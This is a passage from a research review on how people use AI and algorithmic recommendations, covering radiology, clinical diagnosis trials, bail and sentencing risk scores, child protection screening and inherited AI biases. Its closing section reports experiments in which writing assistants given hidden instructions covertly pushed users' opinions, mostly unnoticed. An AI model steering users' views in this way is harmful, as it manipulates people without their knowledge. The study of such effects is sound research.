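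The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but did not make them significantly more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their error by 4 percent, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's probabilities helped when they were close to zero, because they correctly steered radiologists away from abnormalities that weren't there. Probabilities in the middle of the range made radiologists less accurate, which cancelled out this gain.

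The harm is puzzling, because someone who reasoned perfectly could give an uninformative prediction no weight and be no worse off. Agarwal and colleagues explain it with a model of how radiologists combine the evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and accounts for what she already knows from the X-ray when judging the strength of the AI's evidence.

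The radiologists gave the AI's evidence an estimated weight of b = 0.26 and their own evidence d = 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI supplies new evidence that should multiply those odds by 4. She should end at 50 percent, but with the estimated weights she ends at about 30 percent. Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but it cannot explain why some decisions got worse, since she still moves in the right direction.

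The other error, which they call signal dependence neglect, can lead her to adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps, but she treats the AI's prediction as if it came from a separate source. Suppose that 20 percent of patients have an abnormality, and that a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow puts this patient's probability at 50 percent. The AI puts it at 35 percent. Her estimate already reflects the shadow, so if the AI usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow is a real abnormality, she should lower her estimate. If she ignores the overlap, she will raise it instead, because 35 percent is above the average of 20. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that in 22.5 percent of assessments the correct adjustment and the one that ignores the overlap pointed in opposite directions. Seeing the AI's prediction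 made those assessments less accurate, as the model implies.

Someone who gives a tool too little weight on average can still make a mistake by following it in a particular case. Automation neglect can therefore be consistent with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists did badly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also differed from one another, and 48 percent of them improved with the AI.

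The radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, and longer experience may change how much weight radiologists give a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 percent of the clots the tool flagged, but by the second year only 12 percent. It is unclear whether this made them more accurate. Patient mortality did not change, but it depends on so much besides how scans are read that a modest improvement in accuracy could easily have no visible effect on it.

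### Trials with doctors

Some recommendations clearly help in real care, especially when the doctor can check them at once. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues of a system that detects possible growths during a colonoscopy. Among 685 patients, the system raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. The doctor can look at the place the system marks, so it takes little effort to tell whether the doctor or the system is wrong. However, most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

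A diagnosis from a language model is harder to check. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors had an hour for up to six cases and were scored on their reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Sánchez, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

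The doctors therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that did far better than them. The scores do not show why. Some doctors may have rejected good answers, while others may never have asked the chatbot for them. GPT-4's lead might also be smaller in a consulting room, because the written cases already contained the relevant findings, which a doctor would normally have to draw out of the patient.

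Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses when they used AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Wang and colleagues, in a meta-analysis that *AI Consilium* also cites, found that clinicians with language models did better on average than those without them on several diagnostic measures, but warned of a substantial risk of publication bias.

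Other researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice. In a randomised study of written cases, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians recommendations from systematically biased AI models, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below its unaided level, a comparison that Dratsch and colleagues' experiment lacked. Training may not be enough to prevent such harm, since Sánchez cites a trial in which a language model's errors misled even doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy. But none of these studies can show whether a tool does more harm than good overall, because the researchers decided how often it would be wrong.

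In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. Each doctor answered alone, then saw the answer a language model had actually given, whether right or wrong, with links to medical sources, and could change their own. Across 736 decisions, the share of correct answers rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the questions without seeing the model's answers, so some of this gain may have come from reconsideration.

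The published counts allow the same calculation as in the opening example. Doctor and model were both right in 473 decisions, only the model in 171, only the doctor in 48 and neither in 44. Always following the model would have given 87.5 percent correct answers, and always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 94 percent. The doctors accepted the model's advice in 110 of the 171 cases where only it was right, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where only they were right. They therefore made 17 errors by following bad advice (over-reliance, or the false reliance in the paper's title) and 61 by rejecting good advice (under-reliance).

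The doctors partly judged the advice by its sources, which was reasonable. When most of the doctors rating a question thought that at least one source supported the model's answer, the answer was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise. But apparent support from a source also made the model's errors harder to reject. In a small sample of cases where the model was wrong, doctors who had initially been right kept their answer 23 of 25 times when they saw no support for the model's answer, but only 8 of 23 times when they thought a source supported it.

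### When the machine gets better

Suppose developers improve the tool in the opening example until it gets 950 of the 1,000 cases right, while the doctor alone still gets 700. Both are now right in 680 cases, only the tool in 270, only the doctor in 20 and neither in 30. If she keeps the same habits, she decides correctly in all 680 cases where both are right, 243 of the 270 where only the tool is right and 6 of the 20 where only she is right, for a total of 929. That is 119 more than with the old tool but 21 fewer than the new tool would get alone, because she overrides it correctly 6 times and wrongly 27 times. To match the tool without handling its errors any better, she would have to reject its advice in only about 2 percent of the 270 cases where it is right and she is wrong. Even if she always chose correctly when they disagreed, she would add only 20 correct decisions to the tool's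 950.

A better tool can therefore make a person more accurate than she was before, but still less accurate than the tool would be alone. The relevant comparison depends on whether the tool could decide alone. Where a person has to make the decision, as in many courts and welfare offices, it may be enough that people decide more accurately with the recommendation than without it. A hospital that is free to automate some readings has to ask whether doctors' overrides make the readings more accurate than the tool's own.

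Complementarity would be possible even with a much better tool if people could easily spot its remaining errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examined this for forecasts of real-world events and found that current models' errors did not relate to human errors in the way complementarity requires. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had limited success. People may still contribute information that a model lacks, as the radiologists did when they had the patient's clinical history.

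The tool's lead may also be smaller in practice than in tests. With Chanda and colleagues' system for retrieving sources, GPT-5 correctly answered 93 percent of a selected set of dermatology questions. It scored 80.5 percent on questions about case reports published after its training. The two scores are hard to compare directly because the newer questions required free-text answers, but the model may also have seen some of the older questions during training.

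An organisation can divide cases between people and AI instead of showing a person every recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, given the costs of errors and of radiologists' time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. If it costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, and should decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction, because they combine it so poorly with their own evidence. If radiologists combined the two correctly, it would be worth involving them in many more cases and showing them the prediction. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work between people and AI also tended to have better results, though they may have differed in other ways.

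Such a division depends on the AI's probabilities being as accurate in the hospital as they were in testing. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that did poorly when researchers tested it independently. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a hospital let such a model decide alone, doctors would not be able to correct its mistakes.

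## What changes when courts and public agencies adopt risk scores?

Judges still decide every case when they have a risk score, so a score can affect defendants only by changing what the judge does. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects of risk scores "depend crucially on" how judges use them. Earlier forecasts largely left this out. For example, a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24 percent, without increasing the jail population, by choosing better whom to hold before trial. In the simulation, the algorithm made these decisions instead of a judge.

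### An early change in Kentucky that faded

In 2011, a new law in Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people they released rose only slightly, and over the next few years they returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crimes by defendants awaiting trial also rose somewhat.

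A before-and-after comparison can't separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Kentucky's law was a broad reform that also dealt with arrests and drug offences. Even an effect of the bail rules alone may have come from judges learning something from the score or just accepting the new default. Albright, who studied bail recommendations, argues that algorithms can change decisions by altering incentives as well as by supplying predictions.

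In 2014, Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, replaced an older risk tool with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 US jurisdictions have now used. The county also changed related policies, which again makes the tool's effect hard to separate from the effects of other changes. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* therefore first reports on the reforms as a whole, and a second report examines the role of risk-based decisions.

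### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. One tool covered people convicted of nonviolent felonies, mostly drug and property offences. If a person's score fell below a cut-off, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people who scored just below the cut-off, whom the algorithm recommended for diversion from jail or prison, with people just above it. The two groups are almost equally risky, so any sharp difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, even though they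 diverted fewer than half of the people it covered.

This comparison applies only to people near the cut-off. To estimate the effect on the whole system, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for eligible offences with the change for offences the tool did not cover. This assumes sentences for both groups of offences would otherwise have followed the same trend. In Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), the estimated effect on the chance of incarceration is 1 percentage point, give or take 1.7, so there was no detectable change overall. Judges seem to have shifted jail and prison terms from people with low scores to people with high scores.

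There is no sign that this reshuffling reduced reoffending, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous people. The share of people convicted of a new felony within three years rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, give or take 1.0, from about 19 percent. With six or eight years of data instead of four, the estimated increase was about 1 point and just statistically significant, though it would be a mistake to make much of so small an increase.

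One reason may be that the score predicted reoffending poorly. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender as riskier only about 58% of the time. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with more information and a more flexible method, but it reached only 59%, so the tool was about as good as the available data allowed. People convicted of similar low-level offences are hard to tell apart, and judges may already have known much of what they could learn from the score.

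Judges also had aims besides preventing crime. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they tend to have high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points, and the gap in sentence length would have grown by 53 percent instead of 12 percent.

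This leniency is a series of errors only if reoffending is all that matters, and a judge may also think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. In the published version of the study (2024), Stevenson and Doleac write that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they had "alternative objectives". If judges do have other goals, earlier research that treated every risky release as a failed prediction overstated how badly judges predict and how much an algorithm could help them.

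They also tested whether prison makes high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. They found no evidence of this over the seven years after sentencing. As in Kentucky, the influence of the scores seems to have declined over time.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County in Wisconsin tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomised trial. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing there for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the defence asked for a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. The official in charge called the decision "a close call", decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and ordered a signature bond.

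The PSA scores a person's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for the risk of new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A second formula, which reflects the county's policies and resources, turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court staff calculated the PSA for everyone but printed it for the hearing only if the case number was even. The court commissioners at these hearings (called judges in the research papers) also had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

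Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Judges ordered signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 with it, so the PSA seemed to have almost no effect. There was weak evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men with high scores, but only 400 of the arrestees were women and the data were preliminary.

The totals conceal some movement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including the recommendations that the judge never saw. Their counts give these rates:

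| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

The recommendations made judges harsher towards some people and more lenient towards others, and the two changes cancelled out in the total.

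It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who goes on to commit a crime, or require cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Court records show only the first kind of mistake, because nobody can observe what a person who had to post cash would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

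Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomisation to get around it. Let *s* be the share of all arrestees who would commit no new crime if they received a signature bond. Then

share given cash bail needlessly = *s* − share given a signature bond who commit no new crime

Nobody knows *s*, but PSAs were randomly assigned to cases, so *s* should be about the same in both groups and cancel out in the difference between them.

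In Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts, the share of arrestees who received a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4 percent without the PSA and 53.1 percent with it, so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. Together, these changes amount to 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

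Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how decisions based on the PSA alone would have compared with the judges' decisions. No group in the trial had its cases decided this way, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for the difference. These limits still showed that following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail more often, particularly for non-white arrestees. Decisions generated by Llama 3, an open language model given the same information, were also too harsh. The estimates indicate that judges could not have improved their decisions simply by following the PSA more often. The researchers also found no evidence that judges were good at identifying which recommendations to reject. They present the analysis as an illustration of their method on interim data.

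The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with a two-year follow-up. It found modest but statistically significant changes in decisions. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it was not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

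These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. Of the people whose hearings included the PSA, 28 percent were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent of those whose hearings did not. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people scored as low risk. The second is that the choice of bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The other 95 percent would behave the same way under either, so even bail decisions based on perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes. This estimate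 also complicates Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure, which counts cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, whether or not cash bail would have stopped them.

Like the Colorado trial, the Dane County trial would not detect a lasting change in the commissioners, because the same commissioners handled cases with and without the PSA. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to examine how a trial's design can affect its result, by reassigning cases to simulated judges. The simulated judges' biases are assumptions, so the exercise can indicate what might distort a trial but not whether this happened in Dane County.

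### Child protection workers and wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to study what child protection officials do when a particular score is wrong, which the court studies can't show. The first version of the county's screening tool sometimes displayed incorrect scores because database queries returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and checked whether screeners had followed the wrong ones.

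Screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. For example, they sent investigators to some families whose scores were mistakenly low. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, screeners could look up a family's child welfare history themselves, so they had the correct information when the tool miscalculated it.

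The students in Skitka's flight simulator also had correct information, and many followed the aid anyway. Screeners may have acted differently because they had heard a caller describe the family before looking at the score, while the students were busy with a joystick when the instruction appeared. The county also intended the tool mainly for calls that left the risk unclear, which may have encouraged screeners to treat it as a supplement.

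The fault did not affect families at random, though, so the affected families may have differed from others in ways that also influenced screeners. It also produced errors that a careful person can find by reading the file. Screeners who catch those errors won't necessarily notice when a model gives too much weight to an old conviction, because in that case every fact in the file is correct.

Grimon and Mills could measure what happened to the children because they randomly chose which households' scores workers saw. They assigned each household to a group the first time it was referred during the trial and kept it there until the trial ended. An earlier trial had assigned scores by day and team. Since most referrals concern families who have been reported before, many families in its comparison group could later be referred on a day when workers had the scores.

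Unlike the studies of courts, this trial found a benefit. Children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers could see their household's score. An investigation can lead to help for a family or to a child's removal, so it may affect a child's safety more than the choice of bond affects an arrestee's conduct. However, the workers knew that the trial withheld scores at random. The trial would understate the benefit if they examined families without scores more carefully to compensate, and overstate it if they had come to depend on the scores and did worse without them.

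### Agencies where staff rarely override

In some agencies, staff almost never change the computer's result. In 2014, Polish labour offices began using a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change a person's profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

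Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system assigns one of five levels of risk, which determines the protection the woman receives. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the system's level in 95 percent of cases.

These figures are not enough to show automation bias, because judges often make the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation. In the Dane County trial, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 76 percent of the time when they saw it, and made the decision it would have recommended about 70 percent of the time when they did not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by fewer than six cases in 100, though an auditor with only the first figure might think the PSA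 was deciding three cases in four.

A clerk and a risk tool can agree often by chance if both put most cases in the same category. Suppose the tool rates 95 percent of cases as standard, and a clerk who never looks at the tool also rates 95 percent as standard. If their ratings are unrelated, they will agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 percent of cases.

An override rate also doesn't capture the judgement people use before the score is calculated. A police officer or clerk who fills in the questionnaire has to interpret what the person says. If they expect the score to be wrong, they can answer a doubtful question differently, and the record will then show that they agreed with the score. In VioGén, an officer who thinks the risk level is too high can't lower it, so that disagreement never appears as an override either.

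High override rates are also hard to interpret. Judges in Virginia rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion, but the recommendations still changed sentences for defendants whose risk scores were near the cut-off.

| System | How often staff departed from the recommendation | Comparison without the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, nonviolent offences | More than half of recommended diversions | People just above the cut-off |
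| Dane County, bail | 24% of cases | Judges differed from the unseen recommendation in 30% of cases |
| VioGén, Spain | 5% of cases | None |
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | Under 1% of cases | None |

The fault in Allegheny came closer to testing automation bias than the Polish figures or the Spanish audit did, because researchers could tell which scores were wrong. Still, the very low rates at which officials change results are worrying, because if clerks change fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, they are correcting very few of the system's mistakes after it produces a result, unless it makes hardly any.

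### How local rules change the result

Some of a risk score's apparent effect comes from the rule attached to it. In Virginia, people who scored just above the cut-off had noticeably different chances of going to jail from people just below it, even though their risk was nearly the same. Judges learned almost nothing from the scores about how the two groups differed in risk, but the guidelines recommended diversion only for the lower-scoring group. The choice of cut-off can affect a large share of cases. *Judging Risk*, a set of studies of Virginia judges, reports that 46 percent of the people who qualified for the nonviolent assessment in 2016 scored as low risk. Dane County's formula combined the PSA with the county's own policies and resources, so another county could give a person with the same scores a different recommendation.

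The rules for departing from a risk score's recommendation also matter. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, the county's commissioners may use the PSA but need not follow it. The PSA had a modest effect on their decisions. Kentucky asked judges to give a reason for departing, and the change in their decisions still faded. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that introducing a risk score can bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from it. But a penalty would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. In Virginia, it would have sent more young people to prison, which many judges evidently did not want.

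A rule can also have effects its designers did not intend. In Virginia's second tool, for sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentencing range by up to 300 percent, while a low score changed nothing. People just above the cut-off did receive sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it. Yet *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac) found that sentences rose sharply for sexual assault and fell for rape.

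Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the fall happened because a low score gave judges political cover. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who then reoffends does a judge more harm than locking up someone who would not have. Being able to point to a low score after a release goes wrong makes leniency less dangerous to a judge's career. This remains a hypothesis, but it could explain how a tool that could only recommend harsher sentences led to some lighter ones. The fall is unlikely to mean that judges had learned how rarely these offenders reoffend, because the tool ranked people without giving any rates.

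Workload may help explain the difference between the Polish clerks and the Colorado child protection teams, who discussed each family before they looked up a score. The Panoptykon Foundation attributed the clerks' reluctance to change profiles partly to lack of time and fear of their supervisors. Adensamer and colleagues cite research by Christin in which court staff avoided algorithmic systems where they could and relied on their own judgement. They also cite other work in which staff with little say accepted the computer's decisions without question. How much freedom people have at work could therefore determine whether they reject too many recommendations or too few.

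These comparisons between agencies are only suggestive, because Kentucky, Virginia, Dane County, Poland and Spain differ in their tools, laws and the people they deal with, as well as in their rules for overrides. A direct test would keep the same score and randomly vary the cut-off, the default or the paperwork, but the trials in Dane County and Colorado varied only whether officials saw the score.

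## Do people keep a machine's errors after the machine is gone?

The trials in Colorado and Dane County could not detect a lasting change in the officials themselves. Detecting one would require researchers to give advice to a randomly chosen group, withdraw it, and then compare the group's unaided judgements with those of people who never received it.

The test is most informative when the advice contains a systematic error, meaning it is always wrong about one kind of case. Anyone can make a random mistake, but if only the people who had the advice later make that particular mistake, they probably picked it up from the machine. The comparison group is necessary because people's answers also drift with practice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, for instance, Glickman and Sharot found that people judging whether sets of faces looked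 sad or happy started with a slight bias, which faded before they saw any AI advice.

### An invented disease

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) used a made-up disease so that nobody could have prior knowledge of it. Participants looked at squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, described to them as tissue samples. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. The other half learned the opposite rule, to rule out any effect of the colours. The samples ranged from 20 to 80 percent dark, and everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before starting.

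Participants with the AI saw a label, "positive" or "negative", above each sample. There was no real AI, and Vicente and Matute chose the labels themselves. The labels were correct for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten that were 40 percent dark and 60 percent light. In the first two experiments, the first ten labels were all correct, which gave participants time to start trusting them.

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed the labels. Students who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.69 among those who did not. The other two experiments, with about 200 online participants each, included a phase without the AI. In the second, one group had the AI for 60 samples and then judged 25 without it, while the other group never had it. In the third, everyone judged 40 samples with the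 AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without, and the screen stated whether the AI was connected. The table shows how often participants misclassified the 40/60 samples.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2: AI, then unaided | 35% | 18% |
| 2: unaided throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3: AI, then unaided | 37% | 33% |
| 3: unaided, then AI | 7% | 37% |

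The second experiment provides the cleanest comparison. After the labels disappeared, people who had seen them still made this error more than three times as often as people who never had. A little under half of the extra errors remained. In the third experiment, most of the extra errors remained after the AI was disconnected, and the decrease was not statistically significant.

Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors. Participants who began unaided classified 93 percent of the 40/60 samples correctly, but once the AI's labels appeared, they made as many errors as the group that had started with the AI. The experiment ended there, so it can't show whether people with prior practice would have stopped making the error sooner after losing the AI.

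In the second experiment, 58 percent of participants who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81 percent of all participants in the third. But a person can notice one or two wrong labels without working out that the AI is always wrong about one type of sample. Participants' error rates varied widely, so the averages probably combine people who copied most of the AI's errors with people who copied few or none.

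One explanation Vicente and Matute consider is that participants stopped looking closely at the samples while they had the labels and needed time to start again, much as Bainbridge's operators do badly in the first minutes after taking over. If so, the participants' errors should have declined over the unaided phase, but in the third experiment they did not decline significantly.

The alternative is that participants had learned a new criterion. All the AI's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the rule that a sample is positive if more than about 35 percent of its cells are dark. Someone who had learned this rule would also call a sample positive if it was exactly half dark and half light. Vicente and Matute included five such samples, which have no correct answer and which the AI had never labelled, in the unaided phases. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified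 an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 3.72 and 2.65. This favours the explanation that participants learned a new criterion, though both explanations may be partly true.

Medicine differs from the coloured-squares task in that doctors have training and eventually learn what happened to the patient, but outcomes don't always correct a false belief. In the experiments described in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians used an AI system that wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for everyone, and in another it did nothing for anyone. In both cases, the physicians gave it more often to the patients labelled sensitive and judged it more effective for them, although they could see which patients recovered. A doctor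 who believes the label and treats most of the "sensitive" patients sees many of them recover after treatment and has few untreated ones to compare them with, so the belief seems to be confirmed.

### A clinician who learned to predict the model

*When the Model Trains You* (Kwong and colleagues, 2024; covered by Medical Xpress, 2024) reports a possible clinical case involving one nurse practitioner, Mandy Rickard, at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that can be a sign of a blocked urinary tract. She reads their ultrasounds and helps decide which children need an invasive nuclear scan. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted from the ultrasounds how serious each case was.

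The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers run it on current patients without using its output in their care. *The silent trial* describes the first of these trials, in 2020. A separate research team recorded the predictions and the clinical team did not see them, so that the predictions could not influence decisions. But Rickard was repeatedly exposed to the model through her work with it, and she found that she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80 to 58 percent.

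Kwong and colleagues call this induced belief revision. They think it can come from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs and outputs, or from collecting and labelling the data to build one. If so, a clinician's judgement could change before the model exists.

This is weak evidence on its own. SickKids attributes the change directly to the model and reports no other changes to Rickard's practice, but three more years of reading ultrasounds could also have made her more confident about skipping a scan. There was no similar clinician without the model to compare her with. The fall in scans also doesn't show whether she had become better at recognising harmless cases or more willing to risk missing a blockage.

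Even the possibility that Rickard has absorbed the model's criteria creates a serious problem for anyone evaluating the model afterwards. Suppose the hospital runs a trial in which she sees the model's prediction for half the children and scans 58 percent of them. If she has absorbed the criteria, she will also scan about 58 percent of the other half. The trial will find no effect, even if the model caused the whole fall in scans from 80 percent.

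The same influence could make the model look more accurate than it is. The developers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction, and clinicians help decide who has surgery. If those clinicians have adopted the model's criteria, their decisions will match its predictions more often, even if the model is no better at finding blocked kidneys. A hospital could then wrongly conclude both that the model is very accurate and that it makes no difference to care.

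Rickard's team recommends limiting a model's influence on clinical users during development, especially where one person provides most of the care. A later trial would also need a comparison group of clinicians who have never worked with the model. Such a group is hard to find in a small specialist clinic, and would be equally hard to find in a county where every screener has used the same risk score for years.

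### Writing assistants that take sides

Questions of opinion usually have no correct answer, so researchers studying a machine's influence on opinions look for a shift towards the machine's position instead of counting errors.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to discuss, in a mock Reddit thread, whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favorable to social media in one group and critical of it in the other.

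People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in a given sentence as people who wrote alone. This could partly reflect convenience, since accepting a suggestion puts the assistant's opinion into the post. The survey that followed is better evidence that opinions changed, because participants answered it without the assistant. Among those whose assistant had favoured social media, 45 percent said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The assistant critical of social media shifted opinions by a similar amount in the opposite direction. Both shifts were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, even though Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately made the assistant very one-sided.

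Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10 percent of those who probably already agreed with the assistant said so, compared with 30 percent of those who probably disagreed. These groups are approximate because participants reported their earlier opinion only after writing, when the assistant might already have affected their answer.

In the second of two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while people who wrote alone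 did not move.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. To test whether the arguments alone could explain the shift in opinion, some participants read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, instead of receiving them as suggestions. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list, moving opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale compared with people who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted no suggestions, but these people had chosen to reject them, so they may already have differed from the comparison group.

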